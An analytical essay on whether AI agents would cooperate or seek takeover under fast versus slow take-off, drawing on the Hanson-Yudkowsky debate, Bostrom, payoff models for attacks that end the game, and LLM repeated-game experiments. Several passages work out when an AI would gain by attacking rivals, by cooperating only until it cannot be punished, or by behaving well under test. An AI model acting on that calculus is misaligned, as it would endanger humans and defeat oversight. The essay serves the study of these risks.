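# Cooperation between AI agents under hard and soft take-off

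## Hard and soft take-off, and the claim about parity

Take-off is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long it would last, with guesses from a few hours to several decades, and about whether it would leave one AI system in charge or many. Both disputes bear on whether AI systems with different goals would cooperate, by trading with one another and with humans and keeping their agreements, or would attack, expropriate and cheat. A familiar claim is that the speed of take-off decides this, because a fast take-off leaves one AI so far ahead that it needs nobody's cooperation, while a slow one leaves many AIs of nearly equal power that hold each other in check.

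The claim depends on how likely any would-be attacker is to succeed, and on what it would gain or lose by attacking compared with continued peace. The speed of take-off matters here only to the extent that it changes either of these.

### Take-off, lag and decisive advantage

A hard take-off lasts days to months, too fast for rivals or institutions to adjust. A soft take-off lasts years or longer, which gives others time to respond and catch up. The LessWrong wiki entry *AI Takeoff* gives two reasons why take-off might be slow: the learning algorithm may demand more than the hardware can deliver, or the AI may have to learn from real-world feedback, which arrives only as fast as events happen. The entry also defines take-off as ending with a system able to control the fate of civilization. That condition is better left out of the definition, because an AI could far surpass every human without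 gaining such control if a dozen rivals did the same.

The lag is the time a follower takes to reach a capability after the leader has reached it. A leader has what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are enough for it to dominate the world completely against all opposition. Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the circumstances. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because the holder has to withstand present and future attacks as well as carry out its own. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, uses a stricter definition that requires an effective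 countermeasure to every possible move by the opponents.

Historical analogues are rough at best. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, one reader offered Cortés and Pizarro, who overthrew large empires with a few hundred men each. Others answered that disease and local allies accounted for much of their success. Daniel Kokotajlo, replying years later, thought the allies made the case more apt, since an AI could also work through human factions. The reader who raised Cortés and Pizarro also suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first atom bombs. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity. A third commenter imagined that the attack had offered even odds of hegemony or destruction.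 He thought the American government would probably have declined such a gamble, but an AI without aversion to risk might have taken it. An agent may therefore attack without a decisive advantage if it values the prize highly enough and does not much mind the risk.

In a unipolar outcome, a single agent holds decisive power over the future, while in a multipolar outcome several independent agents hold it. Bostrom calls a single decision-maker at the top of a world order a "singleton". *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of exploring decentralised futures, treats the two outcomes as ends of a spectrum and places a handful of governments running separate national AI projects somewhere in the middle.

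Parity is rough equality of power, such that no agent can easily and reliably defeat another. The agents need not be equally clever. Takahashi argues that many prediction problems grow polynomially or exponentially harder with their size, so extra computing power generally yields only a logarithmic improvement. A slightly better forecaster would not automatically be able to repel its rivals' attacks, and an agent would need orders of magnitude more computing power than any other to be safe from being outwitted. Defection means attacking, expropriating or breaking an agreement when cooperation was available.

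### The debate of 2008

Much of the argument goes back to an exchange of blog posts between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden, self-reinforcing rise in an AI's ability.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected the AI revolution to be gradual, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which many people improved many technologies over decades or centuries. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a gifted team that tried to build them. Hanson suggested that if any small group could improve its own tools until it took over the world, this team was a plausible candidate. Instead,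 it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never improved the minds that used them, whereas an AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the rewriting. To show how little time a leader might need, he imagined a state that is one day ahead in running emulated human researchers on chips, in a world that already has advanced nanotechnology. Within an hour the researchers might upgrade themselves to a hundred thousand times human speed, and within another hour to a million times. He had already written in June 2008, almost in passing, that a self-rewriting AI would not be "bound to cooperation with large societies of equal-level entities with different goal systems".

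That November, Yudkowsky illustrated the point with a choice between two payoffs. An "unFriendly" AI, roughly one whose goals give no weight to human welfare, has just gained a decisive first-mover advantage. It gets 10 "utilons", units of whatever it values, if it shares its technology and trades, and 1,000 if it takes over the universe. He thought the decision was obvious. It is obvious given those numbers, but the comparison treats success as certain and includes no rival who could make the takeover fail.

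Hanson objected for a different reason. He wrote that people can frame any important technology as a winner-take-all contest, and that a total war "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". Most conflicts in modern societies, he argued, take place inside systems of peace and property, where the winners rarely do the losers much harm. If "unfriendly" simply meant an AI that saw itself in a total war, then of course it would fight. Yudkowsky answered that the option of taking over comes from the technology itself and would exist whatever anyone believed. The two men were partly addressing different questions, since Yudkowsky was discussing whether an AI would be able to attack and Hanson whether it would have a reason to.

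### Speed, numbers and values

Writers on take-off often fail to separate how fast capability grows, how many agents end up powerful, and whether those agents' goals suit humans. A writer on the economics site Econlib, siding with Hanson, expects any superintelligence to arrive in a "gradual and decentralized manner", as if gradual growth and decentralized power went together.

A decisive advantage or a singleton can arise without a hard take-off. Bostrom thought that the leading project might well gain a decisive advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast", according to a reader's summary of *Superintelligence*. Kokotajlo also claimed, in the title of a 2019 essay that the EA Forum lists as further reading, that a soft take-off can still lead to decisive advantage. A singleton could also form politically, without a technological leap. Yudkowsky's examples of singletons included a federated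 world government with its own military and a constitutional system under the ultimate control of a majority vote.

Fast growth could also be spread across many AIs. Yudkowsky described and rejected a scenario in which many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills and improve as a group. Their combined output keeps growing, with a much shorter doubling time, though no single AI could achieve this alone. He argued that two AIs with different internal designs would find it very hard to exchange what they had learned, and harder still to exchange improvements to their code, so each improvement would tend to stay with the AI that made it. If such exchanges became easy, his case for a single winner would weaken even if growth were fast.

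He distinguished three kinds of technological landscape along these lines:

- On a smooth one, nobody takes all, even if the participants keep their discoveries to themselves.
- On a somewhat steep one, secrecy lets one participant pull ahead by compound growth, while sharing keeps everyone in the race.
- On one with cliffs, a participant may share everything up to a certain date and then make one further discovery that gives it the option of taking over.

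Yudkowsky put AI in the landscape with cliffs and nanotechnology probably in the steep one. He thought the expectation of a winner-take-all contest could bring that contest about only in the steep landscape.

Hanson listed factors that affect the gap between a winner and its competitors. Cumulative advantage and designs that depend on a few crucial choices widen the gap, while information leaks and a winner's need for inputs from other firms narrow it. His original list did not include speed of growth, though Yudkowsky proposed a related factor, the rate at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. Hanson's historical evidence also counts against a simple link between speed and concentration. The form of life now on Earth seems to have eliminated all others, but farming and industry, which both accelerated growth, left much less inequality between winners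 and losers. Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily.

Whether an AI dominates its competitors is a separate question from whether its values are good. In the same post, Hanson had described an innovation that let one competitor dominate the others as "unfriendly". Yudkowsky objected that a mind more powerful than any other can be perfectly friendly if it does not kill people or order them about, and Hanson reworded the sentence. The same confusion arose six years later in Grace's reading group, where one participant complained that the theory of a fast take-off to a singleton assumes egoistic AIs. Another replied that an agent might seek ultimate control for the sake of others, such as to prevent murder and torture. Having many AIs does not ensure good values either. Yudkowsky warned that in an economy of fast artificial minds, biological humans could resemble a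 country that cannot receive investment or adopt new technology.

### The claim as premises

With these distinctions in place, the claim about parity breaks down into six statements:

1. A hard take-off produces one dominant AI.
2. Nobody can punish a dominant AI.
3. An agent that nobody can punish has no self-interested reason to cooperate.
4. A soft take-off produces many AIs of nearly equal power.
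5. Near-equals can punish defection.
6. Near-equals therefore cooperate.

Whether the claims about what each kind of take-off produces are right depends on how a head start turns into a gap in power. Grace's readers debated an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One of them thought this too strict, because a project could instead overpower the relevant armies or steal faster than the world economy grew. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that a firm that grew so rich would more likely have its assets confiscated than get away with theft. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise, but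 without such changes he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Takahashi allows for an intermediate case, in which an agent gains a temporary lead by luck and converts it into a decisive one before the others catch up. On that view, the outcome depends on how much the leader can do within the lag, and a soft take-off with a long lag might give it plenty of time.

Whether anyone can punish the leading AI depends on what "dominant" means. Takahashi's strict definition stipulates that no one can. An AI that is dominant only in the sense that it could wreck its rivals might still suffer their retaliation. It then matters whether it can strike before they can defend themselves, and how sure it can be of that beforehand. Even an AI that no one can punish might want something from others that it cannot seize, or might doubt that its position is as safe as it looks. The third statement is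 true only if neither possibility holds.

The idea that near-equals can police each other predates the 2008 debate. In an October 2007 talk at Stanford, which a participant in Grace's group transcribed, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a large "ecology" of AIs and humans under a shared constitution. He said humans would probably think too slowly to monitor AIs, but AIs could monitor each other, and each would have an interest in stopping the others from breaking the law.

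A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Singletons Rule OK* gave a more colourful version. Yudkowsky had worried about a sadist who keeps a private star system full of captive minds. The commenter replied that a hundred concerned neighbours could threaten the sadist with star-powered lasers to make him stop. Yudkowsky asked how the neighbours would know what he was doing. Another reader noted that punishing someone uses up resources, so agents under competitive pressure might leave it to others. The first commenter answered that neighbours can demand verifiable accounts of how everyone uses resources, and can replace the resources they use on punishment with what they seize. The main question about deterrence among many agents is whether those answers would hold for superintelligent AIs.

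Agents that can punish each other may still not cooperate. They may fail to agree on terms, or one may strike early because it expects to be weaker later. Even *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which is sympathetic to decentralised worlds, lists among their dangers a continuous risk that individual AIs attempt a takeover. The six statements also don't mention humans. If the AIs did keep the peace among themselves, whether they would show humans the same restraint depends on whether humans, or anyone acting for them, can make the AIs worse off for mistreating humans.

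The argument concerns agents that pursue their own goals and cooperate only when this serves those goals. Such an agent need not be selfish in the human sense. An AI that cares only about making paperclips is one example. An AI that values the welfare of others may cooperate without any threat, and Yudkowsky hoped for a superintelligence that would help humans by nature, whatever they could offer in return. One commenter on *Singletons Rule OK* cited Lord Acton's dictum that absolute power corrupts absolutely. The reply was that "Acton is for humans", since an AI has no human tendency to corruption unless its makers put one in. Goodwill towards humans would not guarantee peace with other AIs. When a member of Grace's group asked whether a benevolent singleton would wage war on a secret project to build a hostile AI, the answer was that it would sabotage the project or contain the result.

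## When cooperation pays an agent

An agent's gain from cooperating usually depends on what its rival does. In the standard game theory model, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice, and each receives one of four payoffs. An agent gets the temptation T if it defects against a cooperator, and the sucker's payoff S if it cooperates with a defector. Each agent gets the reward R if both cooperate, and the punishment P if both defect. The payoffs measure whatever the agent cares about, such as paperclips or power.

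### Three games

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gets T for defecting against a cooperator, R if both cooperate, P if both defect, and S for cooperating against a defector, with T > R > P > S. Defecting is better against a cooperator because T exceeds R, and against a defector because P exceeds S. Two agents that play once therefore both defect and get P, although both would have preferred R. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, uses nuclear arsenals as an example. Building an arsenal costs 1, and a state that has one can take 2 from a rival that has none. T is then 1, R is 0, P is −1 and S is −2, so both states build.

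Using the weapons is a different game. Suppose each state gets 0 if neither strikes. A state that strikes a passive rival gets −2 because the rival retaliates, and the passive rival gets −5. If both strike, each gets −4, because each has destroyed part of the other's arsenal. These payoffs give R > T > P > S, which makes the game a Stag Hunt, named after the story of two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each state does best to hold back if the other holds back, and to strike if the other strikes.

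Whether an agent cooperates in a Stag Hunt depends on how much it trusts its rival. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff when the probability that the rival cooperates is greater than (P − S)/[(P − S) + (R − T)]. With the nuclear payoffs this threshold is 1/3, so a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 1/3 likely to do the same.

In a Harmony game, R exceeds T and S exceeds P, so cooperation is better whatever the other agent does, and trust doesn't matter. The post mentions nuclear deterrence with perfectly secure retaliatory forces as an example. If a first strike cannot weaken the other side's retaliation, a state gains nothing by striking first, even when it expects to be struck.

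### How a race to build AI changes type

The post's main argument is that people have miscategorized the race to build superintelligence. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that arms control would be extremely unstable around the arrival of superintelligence because "breakout" is too easy. This reasoning treats the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side wants to build no matter what the other does.

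The post's model has two sides that either build or pause. If neither builds, both get 0. If one builds, it loses control of its AI with probability q, and both sides suffer the payoff D, for doom. Otherwise the builder gets W and the other side loses as much as the builder wins. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the same risk q applies to the winner's AI. Building against a side that pauses is therefore worth

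T = qD + (1 − q)W.

This is greater than zero, the value of a mutual pause, only if q is less than W/(W + |D|). If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. With W = 1 and D = −9, the four payoffs on either side of the threshold are:

| Risk of losing control | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
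| 5% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.4 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 20% | −1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Stag Hunt |

At a risk of 20%, neither side wants to build if it is sure the other will pause, so an agreement needs verification more than penalties.

The harm from losing the race does not appear in the formula for the threshold, so the post correctly concludes that the fear of losing can never turn the Stag Hunt back into a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the fear still matters because it lowers S, which means a side must be more confident that the other will pause before it should pause itself. In the example with a 20% risk, a side should pause if it thinks the other is at least 44% likely to pause. If losing were five times as bad as winning is good, that minimum would be 71%, so a worried government could accept the whole argument and still race.

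The model also assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat all later ones or prevent their creation, which is close to assuming a hard take-off. In the comments, the post's author says that if a loser's uncontrolled AI could also cause doom, the game could become Harmony over a range of high risks.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one ahead of the other. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing reduces that risk but slows development. The paper varies the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the uncertainty about what superintelligence would require, and the harm from losing control. Both states race if that harm is small and pause if it is large enough. Between these extremes, some cases are a Stag Hunt, and in others the leader pauses while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

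In their model, racing dominates when the states are nearly even, because a little corner-cutting can then decide who wins. This casts some doubt on the claim that near-equals restrain each other. But the players are states choosing whether to build an AI, and the result depends on a large prize for finishing first. It suggests that equality encourages restraint only where a small lead cannot be turned into victory.

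### Repetition and punishment

Even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation can benefit an agent more than defection if the same agents meet repeatedly, because defecting can lose it future rewards. Suppose each agent follows grim trigger, a rule under which it cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Let δ be the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the present one. It combines the agent's patience with the chance that there will be a next round. If a game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, a perfectly patient agent has a δ of 0.9.

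An agent that keeps cooperating gets R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). An agent that defects now gets T once and P in every later round, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what the agent gains by cheating once. The denominator is that gain plus what the agent loses in each round of punishment. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, δ must be at least 2/4, or 0.5.

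P depends on how much the rival can hurt the defector. If the rival is weaker and can push the defector down only to 2.5, the required patience rises to 2/2.5, or 0.8. If the rival cannot push it below 3, the defector does as well under punishment as it did under cooperation, and the required patience rises to 1. An agent that gives tomorrow any less weight than today will then take the extra 2 points now. A powerful AI might therefore cheat a weak partner, even one it expects to deal with for centuries.

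Slow detection also raises the δ that cooperation requires. If a defector can cheat for k rounds before its rival notices, δ^k must meet the threshold instead of δ. In the example with a threshold of 0.5, three undetected rounds raise the required δ to about 0.79. Agents that think and act much faster than those watching them would fit many more rounds into the same delay.

The argument also holds only if the agents don't know which round will be the last. If they both know, neither can punish what the other does in that round, so both defect. Cooperating in the second-to-last round then can't earn cooperation in the last, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction.

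Even when a game has no known end, cooperation is only one of the stable outcomes. Two agents that expect each other to always defect have no reason to start cooperating, however patient they are. In stating the classical result, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) likewise says only that conditional cooperation is an equilibrium of a game with an unknown end if the players are optimistic enough that the game will continue.

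### Attacks that end the game

Grim trigger assumes that the victim survives to retaliate. An agent that can destroy or permanently disable its rival faces a different calculation, since only a failed attack leaves the rival able to punish it. Let C be the value to the agent of continued peace, W the value of victory and F the value of a failed attack, including any retaliation. An attack that succeeds with probability p is worth pW + (1 − p)F on average. This exceeds C if

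p > (C − F)/(W − F).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. With C = 10, F = 2 and W = 30 it is 8/28, or 0.29, so the agent should attack if it has better than about two chances in seven. If victory is worth 100, the figure falls to 8/98, or 0.08. Varying the other values gives a sense of what matters:

| Situation | C | F | W | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 2 | 30 | 0.29 |
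| Larger prize | 10 | 2 | 100 | 0.08 |
| Prize barely better than peace | 10 | 2 | 11 | 0.89 |
| Larger prize, but peace is nearly as good | 80 | 2 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Larger prize, but harsh retaliation | 10 | −50 | 100 | 0.40 |
| Starting case, but peace may not last | 6 | 2 | 30 | 0.14 |

In the last row, the agent sees a 50% chance that its rival will attack it later and leave it with 2, so peace is worth only 6. A more aggressive rival can therefore lower the break-even probability even if the prize stays the same. The agent would compare these break-even figures with its actual chance of success, which depends on how strong its opponents are and how many join in.

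The same formula gives the threshold in the AI race, where a pause is worth 0, winning is worth W and failure is worth D. If the other side pauses, building is better than pausing when the chance of keeping control exceeds |D|/(W + |D|). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 90%, which corresponds to the 10% risk calculated earlier. Yudkowsky's figures of 10 for trade and 1,000 for taking over the universe give a break-even probability of 1%, if a failed attempt is worth nothing. His conclusion that the AI would attack therefore depends on those payoffs, but not on the certainty of success that his example assumed.

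For many goals, victory isn't worth much more than peace. An AI that wants to keep one factory running would gain little from owning a continent, so its W would barely exceed its C. The danger comes from goals that can never be fully satisfied. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible values the last galaxy as much as the first, since each can be turned into about the same number of paperclips. Whatever its rivals hold is a loss to it, and by eliminating them it would gain everything they own and everything they would otherwise have claimed.

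A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* raised the same possibility about the humans in the race. Winning might outweigh even the badness of extinction, because the winner could use all the resources in the reachable universe for their own values. The reader added that human decision-makers don't do such utilitarian sums. An AI with an unbounded goal, however, might do them.

Even for an AI with an unbounded goal, the break-even probability depends on how W compares with C and F. If a paperclip maximiser gets nothing from a failed attack, that probability is C/W, the number of paperclips it could make in peace divided by the number it could make after victory. It would need better than an 80% chance of success to attack if it could make 80% as many in peace, but only better than a 1% chance if it could make 1% as many. Room to grow without taking things from others therefore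 makes even an insatiable AI more careful, while an AI that expects a tiny share risks little by attacking.

Patience supports cooperation in the repeated game, but it can also favour an attack that ends the game. Suppose an agent receives 1 per round under peace, 3 after a victory and 0.2 after a failed attack, and that fighting causes a one-time loss of 10. At a δ of 0.9, the attacker needs a 64% chance of success. At 0.99 it needs only 32%, because the loss from fighting occurs once while the gains from victory continue every round. As δ approaches 1, the figure falls towards the 29% of the starting case. A patient, long-lived AI might therefore be a reliable trading partner while it cannot eliminate anyone, but become dangerous once it can.

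### Language models in repeated games

Researchers have had large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, play many versions of these games. The experiments test whether existing systems respond to the prospect of punishment as the theory says a self-interested agent would.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had five models play ten-round games against each other and against simple programmed strategies. The models knew the number of rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each player 8 points and mutual defection gave each 5. If only one player defected, the defector got 10 and the other got 0. GPT-4 began by cooperating, but it never cooperated again with an opponent that defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. Misunderstanding was not the cause, because GPT-4 defected in every round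 when the researchers told it in advance that this opponent would defect once and then cooperate. Defecting in every round earned it the most points.

Akata and colleagues acknowledge that, in theory, an agent should defect throughout a game of known length. But GPT-4 did not seem to be following this reasoning. It played no differently in the last round, and it did not adjust when the researchers varied the chance that the game would continue. It also became more forgiving when told that other players sometimes make mistakes. In games with 195 human participants, mutual cooperation rose slightly when the researchers had GPT-4 predict the other player's move before choosing its own. Since a sentence in the instructions can change GPT-4's strategy, its play is weak evidence of any fixed disposition.

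Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested the repeated-game condition more closely in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* by varying the chance that the game would end. They ran seven tournaments with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In most of them, 24 players met in pairs, starting with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. The models received the payoffs, the chance of ending and the history of the match. They were told to maximise their total score and had to explain each move.

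With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if δ is at least 0.5. The table shows cooperation rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, the more advanced Google and OpenAI models in the tournaments. In the table, δ is the chance that the match continues, ignoring the 30-round cap.

| Chance of ending after each round | δ | Can grim trigger sustain cooperation? | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
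|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | Yes | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | Yes | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | No | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's behaviour changed roughly where the formula predicts. In the short matches, it mentioned how soon the game might end in nearly all of its sampled explanations. In the one sampled case where it mentioned this and still cooperated, it had miscalculated the expected length as four rounds instead of 1.33. Payne and Alloui-Cros take such errors as signs that the written reasoning guides the moves. GPT-4o mini went against the theory by cooperating more in the shortest matches. It once explained that this could build trust in case the game went on.

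After each round of matches, strategies with above-average scores gained copies and the others lost them. In the short matches, Gemini went from two of the 24 copies to 16, while GPT-4o mini disappeared by the third of five phases. Their final scores per move were fairly close, at 2.21 and 2.17, so the harsh selection rule accounts for much of the difference in copies. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each condition only once. Still, the result shows how a population that starts with many generous agents can end up consisting of calculating ones. If developers or markets kept only the AIs that did best against others, the theory of self-interested agents might fit the survivors better than it fits the average model now.

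Other experiments disagree on whether the prospect of future rounds affects how much models cooperate. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of gossip among AI agents, used a donation game, in which one player decides whether to give up some of its own payoff to benefit another. It reports that most models donated more as the weight on future rounds rose from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.99, and that models built for step-by-step reasoning showed the effect most clearly. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, found that the chance of another round made no difference when the game was simply repeated. When agents could see each other's records, a lower chance of another round was associated with more effective cooperation, contrary to theory.

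*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared games with fixed partners to games with changing partners. Humans cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when partners were shuffled. Most of the models hardly reacted. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%. Phi cooperated more with changing partners (50%) than with fixed ones (28%). Much of the cooperation among current models therefore does not depend on the prospect of meeting again, so a high rate of cooperation is hard to read as support for deterrence. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, which used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and let players exchange messages, models cooperated 89% to 95% of the time through round 15. The models were not told when the game would end, so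 the study reports the rate as a behavioural finding and not as a departure from the mutual defection that theory predicts when the last round is known.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models were about equally good at coordinating and at anticipating their opponents, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over the generations tested.

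So there is no trend to extrapolate to more capable systems. A model's skill at games does not seem to determine how it will use that skill, and Affonso attributes the differences between models mainly to how each company trains them. A model may also act on payoffs other than those in the prompt. For example, a model trained to value fairness can cooperate even when it understands that defection earns more points.

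Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 behaved similarly until the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds, but never in the tenth, when no one could punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, compared with the 10% to 20% that Affonso gives as typical of humans. He interprets this as cooperation for its own sake, though he allows that the model may not have applied backward induction. Since Opus 4.6 mostly copied its opponent's previous move, some of its final defections may have been retaliation. The evidence on both models is thin because they played only against programmed strategies, and only once in each combination of game and opponent.

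Even so, the contrast between the two models is relevant to AIs that might one day be able to attack. Someone who had watched only the first nine rounds could not have predicted from how much each model cooperated which one would stop in the tenth. A long record of good behaviour under threat of punishment fits an AI that is waiting until it can't be punished as well as it fits one that values cooperation. More capable agents might also recognise a test and behave well to protect their reputation. None of these experiments let a player eliminate its opponent, and the stakes were points in a short game, so they provide no estimate of C, F or W for an AI with its own goals.

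## How the speed of take-off turns a head start into a gap in power

A follower three months behind the leader may be almost as capable or vastly less capable, depending on how fast both are improving. If a capability doubles every d months and the follower reaches each level L months after the leader, the leader has 2^(L/d) times the follower's capability at any moment. With a lag of three months and a doubling time of four months, the ratio is 2^0.75, or about 1.7. If the capability doubles every week, there are 13 doublings in three months, and the ratio is about 8,000.

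| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a three-month lag | Lag that gives a tenfold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 times | 3.3 years |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 13 months |
| 1 month | 8 times | 3.3 months |
| 1 week | 8,000 times | 3.3 weeks |

This is the best argument for linking a hard take-off to a single dominant AI. But the calculation assumes that both AIs grow exponentially at the same steady rate, and a large lead in capability need not give an equally large lead in power. For example, if each extra day of foresight doubled the computation a forecast needs, an AI with 8,000 times its rival's computing power could forecast only 13 days further ahead.

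Turning an advance into power also takes time. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, notes that two chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945. Rivals can use such an interval to prepare, and Wu thinks that blocking an attempt at domination usually takes less time than achieving domination. Whether this is true of AI depends on the size of the gap and the balance between attack and defence.

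### A slow start and a fast finish

An AI's improvement may also speed up. Bostrom describes its rate of improvement as the effort and skill applied to improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. At first, most of the effort comes from people. After a point he calls the crossover, the AI contributes more than its project team and the rest of the world combined, and each improvement adds to the effort behind the next.

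In Bostrom's example, one project reaches human-level AI six months before its nearest rival. Each project then needs nine months to get to the crossover and another three to get to strong superintelligence. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12. The follower reaches human level in month 6, so it doesn't get to the crossover until month 15. For three months, the leader has a superintelligence while its rival still depends mainly on human researchers, and he thinks this would give the leader a decisive advantage.

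The length of the first phase, nine months here, doesn't affect this result. The leader finishes before the follower's crossover whenever its head start is longer than the final phase. Here the head start is six months and the final phase is three. If the first phase took nine years, the leader would still finish three months before the follower's crossover, provided it kept its six-month lead. But if the final phase took a year, the follower would reach the crossover six months before the leader finished. A take-off can therefore be soft overall and still end with the gap that people expect from a hard one.

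Another of Bostrom's models shows how such a gap opens. An AI's capability doubles every 18 months until the crossover, doubles again in the next 7.5 months, and reaches a thousand times its crossover level just under 18 months after the crossover. Suppose a follower moves along the same curve six months behind. When the leader reaches the crossover, it is about 1.3 times as capable as the follower. When the leader reaches a thousand times the crossover level, the follower is still below four times that level, so the leader is about 260 times as capable, although the lag is still six months. Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration, and its growth would have to slow down near physical limits.

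Leads of six months are not unusual. Bostrom estimated how long the slower superpower took to match the faster one in six Cold War technologies. The lag was about 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb and 60 for missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. It was only four months for satellites and for intercontinental missiles, and one month for human spaceflight. These lags are longer than a take-off of days or weeks but shorter than one of decades. However, all six technologies needed a great deal of physical construction, so they may be a poor guide to how quickly one software project can catch up with another.

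### What changes the lag

These examples hold the lag fixed, but followers can shorten it by copying. They can read published research, and just knowing that something works saves them from exploring dead ends. Bostrom compares imitation to a headwind that slows the leading cyclist while sheltering those close behind. A follower that falls too far behind may be unable to use what it learns about the leader's methods, just as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter.

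Theft can close a gap much faster than imitation. Someone who steals a trained model gets the leader's current capability at once, no matter how fast the leader has been improving, but still needs enough chips to run it. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series predicting a race to superintelligence, argues that China has a clear path to being competitive unless American laboratories drastically improve their security.

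Trade has a similar effect when a leader sells its technology to rivals who use it in their own research. A leader that refuses to sell keeps the technology private but gives up income it could have spent on getting further ahead.

A shortage of chips or slow physical experiments can hold everyone back. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter in the same series, estimates that automated researchers could compress ten years of algorithmic progress into less than one. It considers several bottlenecks, including limited computing power for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and concludes that none would definitely slow progress. Wu gives physical limits more weight and expects them to leave rivals ample time to catch up. But if a limit slows the leader and the follower equally, the lag between them stays the same, and the ratio shrinks only because each doubling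 takes longer. The follower gains time on the leader only if the leader hits the limit first, which might happen if advances were harder to find than to copy.

The project with the most money can partly overcome the limit on chips by spending more. Bostrom points out that computing power rises roughly in line with spending in the short run, so for about a million dollars a project could give an AI that runs on a personal computer thousands of times more computing power. An AI that already fills a supercomputer would cost far more to expand. If many projects want more chips, they bid up the price, and new chip factories take years to build. If only one project knows how to use the chips well, it might get them for less.

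In Grace's reading group, Christiano described an extreme version of this advantage. If research capacity suddenly became the most valuable resource in the world, a company could go from having 0.01% of the world's resources to having 90%. He thought this was fairly unlikely, because the change would have to be so fast that other investors didn't anticipate it.

Secrecy helps a leader keep what it has gained. Secrets become harder to keep as a human organisation grows, since any employee may leave for a competitor or take a bribe. Bostrom suggests that an AI could avoid this problem because its parts need not have interests of their own.

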